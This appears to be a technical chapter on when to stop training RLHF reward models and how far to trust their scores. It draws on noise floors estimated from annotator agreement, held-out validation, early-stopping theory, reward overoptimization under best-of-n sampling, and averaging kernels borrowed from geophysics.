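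A single noisy measurement can be enough to choose when to stop, even if the size of the noise is unknown. *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems* (Jahn, 2022) proves convergence in probability under white noise for a method that uses part of the data to build the solution and part to check it. The method reaches the best convergence rate under the extra assumption that the true solution has enough weight in every direction, as well as not too much.

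Labels from different annotators on the same pair are repeated measurements in this sense, and their scatter shows how much individual judgements vary. But Harrach and colleagues assume unbiased measurements, and scatter can't reveal an error that all the annotators share. If every annotator overrates long answers, their labels may agree closely, and the estimated noise level will then be low.

### The discrepancy principle in kernel learning

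Celisse and Wahl applied the principle to learning from examples. They study kernel regression with squared error, fitted by gradient descent, ridge or a similar filter, and assume that the noise variance σ² is known. Training stops once the average squared misfit on the training data falls to σ².

This rule balances bias against variance without measuring either. Celisse and Wahl show that the expected misfit minus σ² lies between B − 2V and B − V, where B is the squared bias and V = σ²N/n bounds the variance of a fit with effective dimension N. So when the expected misfit equals σ², B lies between V and 2V. Their main result is that, with high probability, the error at the stopping point is at most a constant times the smallest expected error at any stopping point, plus a term of order σ²/√n.

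The extra term arises because the average of n squared errors is random, and it can be much larger than the error we are trying to minimize. With 100,000 measurements and σ² = 1, that average typically differs from 1 by 0.0045. The best ridge fit in the earlier example had a worst-case squared error of only 0.00013 and used about 22 directions. If the average is 0.0045 too high, the rule continues the fit until it has absorbed the excess, which takes a few hundred directions.

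The plain discrepancy principle is therefore good for rough targets, where even the best fit has an error well above 1/√n. Celisse and Wahl call it useless for smooth targets, where it typically stops too late. Smooth targets include every target in the kernel space, the counterpart of a reward with finite weights. Celisse and Wahl fix the rule by smoothing the residuals, which gives less weight to misfit in the weak directions, where noise dominates. Averyanov and Celisse prove that a smoothed rule reaches the best possible rate for several kinds of kernel space, and in their simulations it performed about as well as cross-validation.

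### A noise floor for comparisons

None of these theorems covers the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so what follows is an extrapolation. The natural counterpart of σ² is the loss that the true reward itself would have. For a pair with win probability p, the true reward's expected loss on a new label is the entropy of the label,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy H(p) of a preference label, where p is the probability of preferring the first option, is 0.693 nats when the two options have equal reward, 0.58 when their rewards differ by 1, and 0.09 when they differ by 4. The average of H(p) over the compared pairs is the noise floor. By analogy with the discrepancy principle, training should stop when the training loss falls to this floor.

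To find the floor, we need to know how p varies between pairs, which we can't learn from one label per pair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a related limit. Suppose we know a pair's true reward gap d, and its one label was equally likely beforehand to be flipped or unflipped. The best possible guess about whether it was flipped is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), or 27% for a gap of 1.

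*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates the noise without repeated judgements, using the lowest error that any preference function could reach on the test data. The true function's error can't be lower than that, so the estimate tends to be too low, and a stopping rule based on it would stop late.

With two labels per pair, we can measure how often annotators agree. Two independent labels agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Suppose that the agreement rate over a whole dataset is 62.5%. Two very different datasets would produce it:

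- Every pair has a win probability of 0.75. The floor is 0.562 nats.
- A quarter of the pairs are certain and the rest are coin flips. The floor is 0.520 nats.

These are the extremes, so the agreement rate bounds the floor but does not determine it. The entropy is a concave function of (2p − 1)², and the average of (2p − 1)² is 2a − 1 for an agreement rate a. The floor is therefore highest when all the pairs are equally uncertain and lowest, at (2 − 2a) ln 2, when every pair is either certain or a coin flip.

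A third label doesn't help tell the two datasets apart, because the chance that three labels are unanimous, 1 − 3p(1 − p), can be calculated from the chance that two agree, 1 − 2p(1 − p). Distinguishing the datasets requires at least four labels on some pairs.

### What published agreement rates imply

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and excluded one who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two annotators both picked a side, their average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.68, which corresponds to 84% agreement if the two sides win equally often. So the floor depends heavily on whether the developer drops near-ties from the dataset, which keeps it low, or forces annotators to choose, which raises it.

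*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own preferences. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases, repeating 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones.

In the largest of these studies, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. The researchers deliberately made the pairs hard to judge by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

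| Labels | Agreement | Lowest floor | Highest floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, both pick a side | about 84% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, all repeats | 68.0% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| – strong preferences | 73.9% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| – slight preferences | 58.6% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Lv and colleagues, two experts | 71.4% | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The small samples also add uncertainty. With 75 repeats, one standard error is about 5 percentage points, which widens the range for all repeats to between 0.37 and 0.56.

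Averages can also hide differences between subjects. The experts consulted by Lv and colleagues agreed more about law (kappa 0.50) than about the arts (0.35). The same calculation puts the floor between 0.34 and 0.41 for law and between 0.45 and 0.51 for the arts. The average loss therefore wouldn't show whether a model was fitting noise in the arts pairs while it could still learn from the law pairs.

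Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels, and conclude that their own system, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But they trained and tested on the majority vote of three experts, and for those votes the bound holds only in one extreme case, where 43% of the pairs are certain and the rest are coin flips. A perfect model then matches 71.4% of the votes. If every pair instead has the same win probability, 0.83, a perfect model matches 92%. The agreement rate is therefore the lowest possible ceiling, and the model may account for much more of the remaining error than they conclude. The loss floor for majority votes is just as uncertain, at 0.40 nats in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

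Collecting more labels per pair resolves this, because one can then compute the entropy of each pair. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgements for each pair of answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and found that the entropy was high on average. Even with 25 labels, the estimated entropy of an uncertain pair is about 0.02 nats too low, because chance makes a sample look more lopsided than the population, but there is a standard correction for this.

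Filtering a dataset can make its labels look cleaner than they are. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus. The noise floor estimated from agreement among the remaining pairs is right for training on those pairs, but too low for the comparisons that users would make.

Disagreement between annotators may not be noise. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) considers annotators who each have a fixed opinion about every pair. If 75% of them always prefer A and 25% always prefer B, a reward model that gives everyone the same score can't get its loss below 0.562 nats, while one that takes the annotator's identity as input could reach zero. The lowest achievable loss, or floor, should therefore be estimated from agreement between annotators for a shared reward model, and from each annotator's agreement with themselves for a personal one. *RLHF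 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no underlying preference and produce an answer only because someone asked. Those labels should count toward the floor for both kinds of model.

### Held-out validation

In practice, developers usually set aside some comparisons, measure the loss on them during training and keep the version with the lowest loss. They can do this without knowing the noise level, because the noise floor adds the same amount to every version's expected loss and so cancels when they compare versions.

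Held-out comparisons also measure the difference between two versions' losses much more precisely than either loss alone. Suppose every pair has a win probability of 0.75, and one version gets all the reward gaps right while another is off by 0.1 on each. Their expected losses differ by 0.0009. With 10,000 held-out comparisons, the standard error of either loss is about 0.005, but the standard error of the difference is only 0.0004, because both versions are scored on the same labels. Distinguishing them with the discrepancy principle would require knowing the floor to within about 0.001, but an agreement rate of 62.5% leaves it uncertain by 0.042.

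The veto does not apply to validation because random errors in the held-out labels are independent of those in the training labels. Memorizing the training errors therefore does not improve a model's predictions on the held-out labels. Worst-case noise could put the same error in both sets, and a bias shared by all the annotators does. If they all overrate length, the held-out loss improves as the model learns to overrate length too.

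Independence also depends on how the developer splits the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* splits by participant, so nobody in the test set appears in training, and chooses the penalty using a further split among the training participants. Lv and colleagues split by question. If the same people or prompts appear in both the training and held-out data, the held-out loss can keep improving because the model is learning their peculiarities, and training then continues past the best stopping point for new users.

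A validation result holds only for comparisons like the held-out ones, however well the developer splits the data. *DualEval* (2026) checked a public reward model against human choices in several subjects. The model matched the human choice in 70.8% of 120 mathematics pairs but only 57.3% of 195 coding pairs. A validation set made up mostly of mathematics pairs would have overstated the model's accuracy on coding pairs.

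The mix of held-out pairs affects the stopping point as well as the final score. Suppose 1% of the pairs test whether an answer gives dangerous help, and the safer answer should win 88% of the time. A reward model that gives both answers even odds loses 0.33 nats on each of these pairs, but this adds only 0.0033 nats to the average loss over the whole set. If further training improves the other 99% by 0.004 nats per pair but reduces the model to even odds on the dangerous-help pairs, training will continue under the stopping rule. Reporting the loss separately for those pairs would expose the problem, provided the developer knows which pairs to look for and has enough of them.

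Validation also measures prediction error, so it can miss large errors in the weak directions. Mücke showed that balancing the prediction error controls the reconstruction error too, but as of 2018 no one had proved an equivalent result for held-out data.

Held-out loss is the better guide to when to stop training a reward model, but the noise floor adds information that validation can't provide. If two labelers agree on 62.5% of pairs and the training loss is well below 0.52, the model is fitting noise, whatever the mix of pairs. If the held-out loss has levelled off at 0.60, it is still 0.04 to 0.08 nats higher than the true reward's loss would be. More training won't close that gap, but better features or more comparisons might. A developer can narrow the range by paying for ten or more labels on each of a few hundred randomly chosen validation pairs.

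## How long to train a reward model

Many published recipes train a reward model for one epoch, a single pass through the comparisons. The theory of logistic regression explains why training too long is harmful, but it gives no reason to think one epoch is the right length.

### Training without a stop

On separable data, gradient descent keeps raising the scores, but more and more slowly. In the earlier example of a single comparison, the gap is 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000, and 9.2 after 10,000.

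With many comparisons, the length of the weight vector keeps growing in this way while its direction settles. Each comparison changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the opposite label, so a comparison with a gap of 5 has nearly 150 times the effect of one with a gap of 10. The comparisons with the smallest gaps therefore dominate late training, and the weights turn toward the *maximum-margin direction*, the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given length. If labels are noisy, many of the smallest gaps will belong to mislabelled comparisons, because the correctly labelled ones move the weights the opposite way, and late training will mostly fit errors.

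Score gaps that grow too large increase the loss on new labels even if the ranking is right. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, so that the true gap between their scores is 1. A fitted gap of 1 has an expected loss of 0.58 nats on new labels. The loss rises to 1.25 for a gap of 4.6 and 2.47 for a gap of 9.2, although the accuracy is 73% for all three gaps. Predicting even odds would give a loss of only 0.69.

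### A theorem on stopping early

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove how much stopping early can help. In reward terms, they assume that the reward is linear in fixed features, the feature differences between compared responses are Gaussian, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also assume at least as many feature directions as comparisons, so the training data are almost surely separable. The typical gap in true reward between compared responses stays bounded, so even the true reward would mispredict a constant share of labels. Gradient descent starts from zero and takes small steps of a fixed size.

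Three measures describe how good a fit is. The first is excess loss, which is the fit's expected loss on new comparisons minus that of the true reward. The second is calibration error, the average squared difference between the predicted and true win probabilities. It is at most half the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 nats means that the root-mean-square error in the probabilities is at most 0.1. The third is the share of new labels that the fit predicts incorrectly.

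For every problem of this kind, if gradient descent is stopped at a suitable time, the excess loss goes to zero as the number of comparisons n grows. To prove this, Wu and colleagues take the true weights, keep only the k directions that contribute most to the reward gaps, and stop gradient descent once its training loss is as low as that of these truncated weights. Their bound on the excess loss has two parts. One shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithms, but grows with the length of the truncated weights. The other is the average squared reward gap that the truncation leaves out. If k grows slowly enough with n, both parts go to zero.

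A second theorem applies when the true weights have finite length and training stops once the training loss reaches that of the complete true weights. Its bound can shrink faster with more data. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as much data, compared with 4 times under the first theorem.

This second rule is a discrepancy principle whose noise level is the training loss of the true weights, though Wu and colleagues don't describe it that way. That loss is a more precise noise level than the label entropy, which equals the true reward's misfit only on average. If every pair has a win probability of 0.75, the true reward's loss on 100,000 comparisons typically differs from the entropy by 0.0015 nats.

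The stopping rule requires the true weights, which no developer knows, and Wu and colleagues say that it is not a practical algorithm. They present their theorems as guarantees for an optimally tuned stopping time. Developers can tune the stopping time on held-out comparisons, because the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss does at least as well as the one the rule would choose, apart from sampling error in the held-out set.

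If gradient descent never stops, the expected loss goes to infinity. The calibration error also stays above a positive constant, no matter how many comparisons there are. In the example with a true win probability of 73%, this error approaches 0.27², or about 0.07.

Dividing all of an overtrained model's scores by a constant would fix the example, where only the size of the gap is wrong, but it can't fix a wrong direction. Wu and colleagues describe a class of problems in which the true reward depends on a few directions and the feature directions outnumber the n comparisons by a factor of order ln n. In these problems, any weights that rank every training comparison correctly have an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by √(ln n). To halve that lower bound, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. With early stopping, the first theorem's 1/√n rate implies that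 16 times as much data halves the upper bound on the excess error rate.

They illustrate this with a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features. With a suitable stopping time, the loss and the error rate were both close to the best possible. Both rose once gradient descent began to fit every training label.

### How close early stopping is to ridge

The match between early stopping and a ridge penalty was close for squared error. For the logistic loss, Wu and colleagues prove a weaker version. Let w be the weights after t gradient steps of size η, and u the ridge solution with λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss L and small enough steps,

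‖w − u‖ ≤ ‖w‖/√2.

The proof needs only two inequalities. The first is a general property of gradient descent from zero:

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

The second holds because u minimizes the penalized loss, which curves upward at least as fast as the penalty does:

L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖² ≤ L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² − (λ/2)‖w − u‖².

Adding them and cancelling gives 2‖w − u‖² ≤ ‖w‖². So the angle between w and u is at most 45 degrees, and w is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as u. In the example with one comparison, the gap after 100 gradient steps is about 1.35 times the ridge gap.

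Two reward models at an angle of 45 degrees still rank a quarter of all pairs differently if feature differences point equally often in every direction. On separable data, the angle shrinks to zero as training goes on and λ falls. Under a common condition on the comparisons with the smallest gaps, the distance between the two solutions also shrinks to zero if λ is matched suitably to t. Wu and colleagues construct a dataset of two comparisons for which the distance grows forever, though extremely slowly.

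### What changes for a reward network

A reward network violates most of these assumptions. The Gaussian assumption matters least, because the first theorem's bound on the loss also holds for features with similarly light tails. The bound also holds for labels that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, but then it no longer limits the calibration error or the error rate.

The theorems' assumption of a linear model matters more. With 4,096 frozen features and 100,000 noisy comparisons, the data are very unlikely to be separable, so finite best weights exist and the scores stop growing. A network trained end to end can often memorize all the labels, so its scores can keep growing, but its features change during training and the theorems don't cover that. Developers also start from pretrained weights and use small batches and variants of Adam, whereas the theorems assume plain gradient descent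 from zero on the whole dataset.

Even in the linear setting, Wu and colleagues say that their bounds do not show the true trade-off between bias and variance, because the curvature of the logistic loss changes during training. The theorems give good reason to expect the loss on new comparisons to fall and then rise, but for a real network, the number of steps before it starts to rise has to be found by experiment.

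### Responses that are rarely compared

A year earlier, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, had traced the harm from long training to uneven data. In their example, response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood fit puts C's reward infinitely far above A's, and a policy that fully optimizes this reward always chooses C.

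More data need not help. If the rare pair makes up 1/n of the comparisons, it appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets of size n, and C wins in 27% of those, or about 10% overall. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure has at least a 9% probability for every n above 500. The estimate does converge to the true reward if the mix of pairs stays fixed as n grows. The failure persists when a dataset keeps adding new, rarely compared responses as it grows, as language-model datasets do.

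Early stopping works well in this example. Suppose C won its only comparison, A won 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with B, and gradient descent starts from equal scores with steps of size 1 on the average loss. The gap between A and B is within 1% of its final value after 10 steps. C overtakes A only after about 600 steps, because its one comparison contributes a thousandth of the loss. Stopping at any point between 10 and about 600 steps gives the right winner.

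Zhu and colleagues prove that after the first training step, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, which here is 461 for A, −462 for B and 1 for C. Early stopping therefore leaves rarely compared responses close to their starting score, although the paper concludes that it penalizes them. B and C are equally bad, but C scores far higher because it was rarely compared. Any other rarely compared response that is much worse than average would get the same undeserved benefit.

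Their alternative to stopping, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each epoch, it replaces each label y with

(1 − β)y + βp,

where p is the model's current prediction for that comparison. With the β of 0.7 that they used for language models, a label of 1 becomes 0.86 if the model predicts 0.8. For frequently compared pairs, the rewards approach their true values before the labels have moved much. For rare pairs, the labels soften first, which removes most of the pull toward extreme scores.

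In theory, this method also needs early stopping. Zhu and colleagues show that, in a simplified continuous version, the only equilibrium has equal rewards and all labels at one half. Their guarantee for frequently compared pairs holds only if training stops before the labels have drifted far. In effect, the method widens the range of good stopping times.

The experiments used reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for the true reward. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one to two epochs. With smoothing, it kept falling until it levelled off, although the procedure also restored the checkpoint with the best validation performance at the end of each epoch. When a policy was trained against the ordinary reward model, its true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps,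 while a policy trained against the smoothed model kept improving.

A penalty, such as the prior that Hong and colleagues put on preference probabilities, can also keep the scores finite. But the optimal score gap for a mislabelled pair still has the wrong sign. A network that can memorize its data therefore still learns the error, so the length of training matters even with the penalty.

### The one-epoch habit

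The habit goes back at least to InstructGPT, the language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022. According to Zhu and colleagues, its developers noted that a reward model can generally train for only one epoch, after which its test loss may rise.

Practice soon varied. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which studied why RLHF makes answers longer, trained reward models until accuracy on held-out comparisons stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. In separate runs of five epochs, accuracy still did not fall significantly. The held-out loss can rise after one epoch even so, because wider gaps between the rewards of two responses can increase the loss without changing which response ranks higher.

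The recipes of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep to one epoch, for differing reasons:

- *Command A* (2025), on Cohere's language model of that name, reports that reward models memorize their data heavily and suffer a "catastrophic collapse" in performance on a second epoch. Its developers instead trained on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons for one epoch and then on about 350,000 better ones.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used one epoch for a reward model based on a 72-billion-parameter network, after trying longer schedules and getting the best results from one.
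- *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained 40 models for one epoch but saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. The last step of the epoch was therefore only an upper limit.
- Aouad and colleagues made one pass in their 2026 experiments on scaling laws.

The clearest evidence against a fixed rule comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, who varied the number of epochs and the learning rate (the step size) separately. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 270,000 comparisons, their benchmark gave these scores:

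| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second epoch added about three points at the two lower learning rates but did harm at the highest, so testing only the highest rate would be misleading. The gains were smaller with another dataset and another base model, at 1.1 and 0.3 points. Of the 18 models that Malik and colleagues list as the best for their combination of base model and data, eight were trained for two epochs.

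### Step size times steps

In the linear theory, the regularization strength is 1/(ηt), so it depends only on the product of the step size η and the number of steps t. The benchmark scores above roughly follow this product. Measured as learning rate times epochs, in millionths, the product is 1 at a score of 57.2. The score rises to 63.5 at a product of 6, then falls to 49.8 at 60. Three epochs at the lowest rate and one epoch at the middle rate both give a product of 3 and a score of 60.0. The evidence for the decline is weaker, because all the scores beyond a product of 9 come from the highest learning rate, which may itself lower the score.

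With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less, so the learning rate times the number of steps is a rough limit on how far any weight can move from its pretrained value. This limit can differ greatly between runs that each last one epoch.

| One epoch in | Updates | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues, smallest dataset | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
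| *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* | about 110 | 0.0000005 to 0.000005 | 0.00006 to 0.0006 |
| Aouad and colleagues, largest dataset | 500 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| *Command A*, first stage | about 3,900 | at most 0.00004 | at most 0.16 |

The two rows for Aouad and colleagues also make their scaling law harder to interpret. They kept the learning rate and the number of comparisons per update fixed, so the reward model with 600 comparisons was trained for one step and the one with 300,000 for 500. Part of the improvement they attribute to more data may come from longer training. Training on the small datasets for more epochs, with a validation set to choose when to stop, would separate the two effects.

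The product is also an incomplete description, because networks of different sizes respond differently to the same movement of their weights, and a smaller batch makes each step noisier. Epochs matter too, because every comparison is new to the model during the first pass, so its loss just before the update is a measurement of held-out loss. From the second pass on, the training loss also reflects whatever the model has memorized. A developer who trains for one epoch therefore has less need of a separate validation set, but still needs one to compare learning rates fairly.

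A sensible procedure is to choose a learning rate low enough that the held-out loss shifts gradually from falling to rising, save checkpoints at regular intervals, measured in updates, and keep the one with the lowest held-out loss. If the dataset grows tenfold, one epoch contains ten times as many updates, and the best checkpoint may come well before the epoch ends.

### Does a low validation loss prevent overoptimization?

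A reward model with a low loss on held-out comparisons may still be a poor target for optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found this in five reward models of 44 million parameters, each trained on the same data for five epochs. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and stood in for the true reward.

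They then optimized against each reward model by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The reward model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, as the true reward of the chosen answers did not start to fall as n rose to 12,500. Some models with lower validation loss did show overoptimization.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are accurate, except that it overrates one response in 10,000 by 5. These errors raise the average loss by at most 0.001 nats, and a validation set of 2,000 pairs has a 67% chance of containing none of the overrated responses. But a sample of 12,500 responses has a 71% chance of containing at least one. An overrated response will usually score highest, because the top score among the accurately scored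 responses is typically only about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

The finding is limited evidence about training length because all five models had trained equally long, and Coste and colleagues describe the differences in their validation loss as minor. Much larger differences may well be informative. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the smoothed reward model had a lower loss and led to a better policy. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the answer it ranked best out of 16.

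The link was weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning. The reward model from the bottom right of their table, which scored 49.8, produced a policy that averaged 60.2 on other tests, while one that scored 67.9 produced a policy that averaged 60.4. With best-of-16 sampling, the same two reward models gave 48.0 and 53.8. Overtraining may still be harmful under reinforcement learning, because Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy, which would hide any later decline.

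All this weakens every stopping rule based on average loss, including the discrepancy principle and held-out validation. These rules can exclude checkpoints that are clearly undertrained or overtrained, but they do little to show which of several checkpoints with nearly equal loss will stay accurate when a policy is optimized against it. Averaging over a larger number of ordinary comparisons won't help much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly recommends evaluating reward models by their calibration and downstream behaviour as well as their held-out accuracy.

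A developer could apply this to training length by shortlisting the checkpoints whose held-out loss is close to the minimum. Each checkpoint would pick the best of n answers to new prompts, and people would compare the picks. The compute needed depends on how rare the errors are. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. At the same rate, 16 answers per prompt would take about one GPU hour, but those 16,000 answers would contain, on average, fewer than two of the one-in-10,000 errors.

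## How far to trust a reward beyond the compared cases

Held-out comparisons test a reward model on pairs like those in its training data. A policy trained against the model soon produces other kinds of responses, and the developer has to decide which of their scores to believe.

### Directions instead of distance

Distance from the training data can be a misleading guide to how far to trust a score. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of frozen features, and two new responses differ in features by z₀. If z₀ is a weighted sum of feature differences that annotators have judged, the reward gap between the new responses is the same weighted sum of the reward gaps for the judged pairs, even when z₀ is large. If z₀ has a component that no such sum can produce, the comparisons don't determine how much that component adds to the gap, even when the component is small.

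Statisticians call a quantity *estimable* if it is a linear combination of the expected values of the observations. According to the manual for SAS, a statistics package, whether a quantity is estimable depends on the design of the study, not on the parameter values. A developer can therefore check it before anyone labels a pair. In the earlier dataset where the longer answer is always more polite, the reward gap between a long, polite answer and a short, rude one is estimable, but the gap between a long, rude answer and a short, polite one is not. For linear problems, Backus (1988) notes in *Confidence Set Inference with a Prior Quadratic Bound* that without other information, the data put no limit on a quantity that is not estimable.

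Most real cases fall between these two. Suppose a reward depends on quality and length, and annotators make 10,000 near-even comparisons. The compared answers vary a lot in quality but little in length, and the two differences are uncorrelated. Each comparison adds a quarter of the squared feature difference to H, the information matrix for the weights.

| | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference within compared pairs | 1 | 0.01 |
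| Information (10,000 × ¼ × variance) | 2,500 | 25 |
| Standard error of the weight (1/√information) | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Error in the reward gap for a typical compared pair | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Error in the reward gap for answers ten units apart | 0.2 | 2.0 |

On pairs like the compared ones, length contributes no more error than quality, so a held-out test would look fine. But for a response ten units longer than its rival, the error from length alone is 2.0, enough to predict an 88% chance of winning when the true chance is 50%. A ten-unit difference in quality gives an error of only 0.2. The error depends on how many times larger the new difference is than the typical difference in that direction, which is 100 times for length and 10 times for quality.

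Doubling the dataset with more pairs of the same kind reduces the error for the longer response only from 2.0 to 1.4. If people care so little about length that they still choose each answer about half the time, 100 comparisons between answers ten units apart in length reduce the error to 0.2, because they carry as much information about length as a million ordinary comparisons.

### What an estimate is an average of

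Geophysicists faced this problem when they tried to infer the Earth's internal structure from a short list of numbers, such as its mass, moment of inertia and vibration frequencies. No finite list can determine a quantity at every depth. Backus and Gilbert (1970) showed that some lists still determine averages over a range of depths, and that the error in such an average grows as the range narrows.

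UC San Diego's *A brief look at resolution analysis* derives the method. In a linear problem, each measurement is a weighted average of the unknown m(r) over depth r, with known weights Gᵢ(r). If we add up the measurements with multipliers aᵢ, we get another weighted average of m, with weights

A(r) = Σ aᵢGᵢ(r).

This function is the *averaging kernel*. We choose the aᵢ to concentrate A(r) around the depth of interest, r₀, while keeping its total area at 1. The width of the peak is the *resolution*. Backus and Gilbert measured it by 12∫(r − r₀)²A(r)² dr, which equals the width of the box for a box-shaped kernel centred on r₀. The noise in the average has variance Σ aᵢ²σᵢ², where σᵢ is the error of measurement i. No choice of the aᵢ minimizes both the width and the noise, so a geophysicist typically fixes an acceptable error and finds the narrowest kernel that achieves it.

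Averages of rewards can also be well determined when individual rewards are not. In the quality-and-length example, if half the answers in a group are ten units longer than a reference answer and half are ten units shorter, length causes an error of 2.0 in each score. The errors have opposite signs in the two halves, so they cancel in the group's average. A reward model could therefore be reliable about which of two policies is better on average and still be badly wrong about the longest answer from each. This cancellation doesn't help with optimization, which selects the answers with the highest scores.

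*Emerging Directions in Geophysical Inversion* (2021) credits the approach with an "inherent honesty", because it starts from what the data can constrain. The review also notes a drawback: one usually can't run further simulations on the results. RLHF has the same difficulty, since policy training needs a score for every response, not a set of averages. But geophysicists also use averaging kernels to interpret models fitted by other methods, and a developer could do the same with a reward model.

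### How much of a score comes from the data

Scientists who measure the atmosphere from satellites have a convenient way to do this. Rodgers (1990), in *Characterization and Error Analysis of Profiles Retrieved From Remote Sounding Measurements*, writes the estimate, for small departures from a reference state, as

estimate = A · truth + (I − A) · prior + noise.

Here the prior is what the method would return without real measurements, I is the identity matrix, and the rows of the matrix A are the averaging kernels. *A Systematic Retrieval Analysis of Secondary Eclipse Spectra I* (2013), which deals with the atmospheres of distant planets, defines each entry of A as the change in one estimated quantity per unit change in one true quantity. Patterns in the estimate come from the measurements when their eigenvalue in A is near 1 and from the prior when it is near 0.

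Rodgers worked out which parts of a satellite instrument's ozone estimates came from the measurements and which came from the prior. Four patterns in the vertical ozone profile came almost entirely from the measurements, three or four more came partly from the prior, and all finer detail came from the prior alone. The method returned a value at every height, but below about 20 km and above about 60 km those values had little to do with the ozone actually there.

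For ridge regression, the eigenvalues of A are the spectral filter factors s/(s + λ), and their sum is the effective dimension. Atmospheric scientists call this sum the "degrees of freedom for signal". *Laboratory study of mineral dust optical properties* (2026) reports a value of 8.07 for nine retrieved parameters. The value is below nine mainly because the measurements only weakly constrain one particle diameter.

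In the reward example, a ridge penalty that adds 25 to the information in each direction is equivalent to a prior that centres both weights on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The quality estimate then gets 99% of its weight from the data (2,500/2,525), but the length estimate gets only half (25/50). If the true weight on length is 0.3, the fit will on average put it at 0.15 and score an answer that is ten units longer 1.5 too low, but the penalty also halves the noise in that score, from 2.0 to 1.0.

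A developer who thinks length should not matter may want more shrinkage. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalize correlation between the reward and a list of features such as length, tone and sycophancy. They report higher accuracy on test data that differs from the training data. In Rodgers's terms, the penalty is prior information. It helps if the listed features are irrelevant to what people want, but removes real signal if they are relevant. It has no direct effect on unlisted features.

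A network trained end to end has no simple formula for A. For many retrieval methods, Rodgers suggests changing the truth slightly in a simulation and recording how the estimate changes. A developer could generate artificial labels for the existing pairs from a known reward, fit a reward model to them, then add a small bonus for citing sources to the known reward and repeat the process with the same random numbers. If only a fifth of the bonus reappears in the second model's scores for new responses, the comparisons have little to do with how the model scores citations. This applies a linear analysis to networks, so the result may depend on the size of the bonus and the starting reward.

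### Optimizing a lower bound

If we know the standard error of a score, we can use it during optimization. Suppose the estimated weights are 1 for quality and 0.3 for length, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.2. One policy adds ten units of length, for an estimated gain of 3, and another adds half a unit of quality, for an estimated gain of 0.5. If we maximize the estimated gain, we choose the first. But even if the true weight on length were zero, we would get an estimate of 0.3 or more 7% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors from each gain leaves −1 for the first policy and 0.48 for the second, so we would choose the second.

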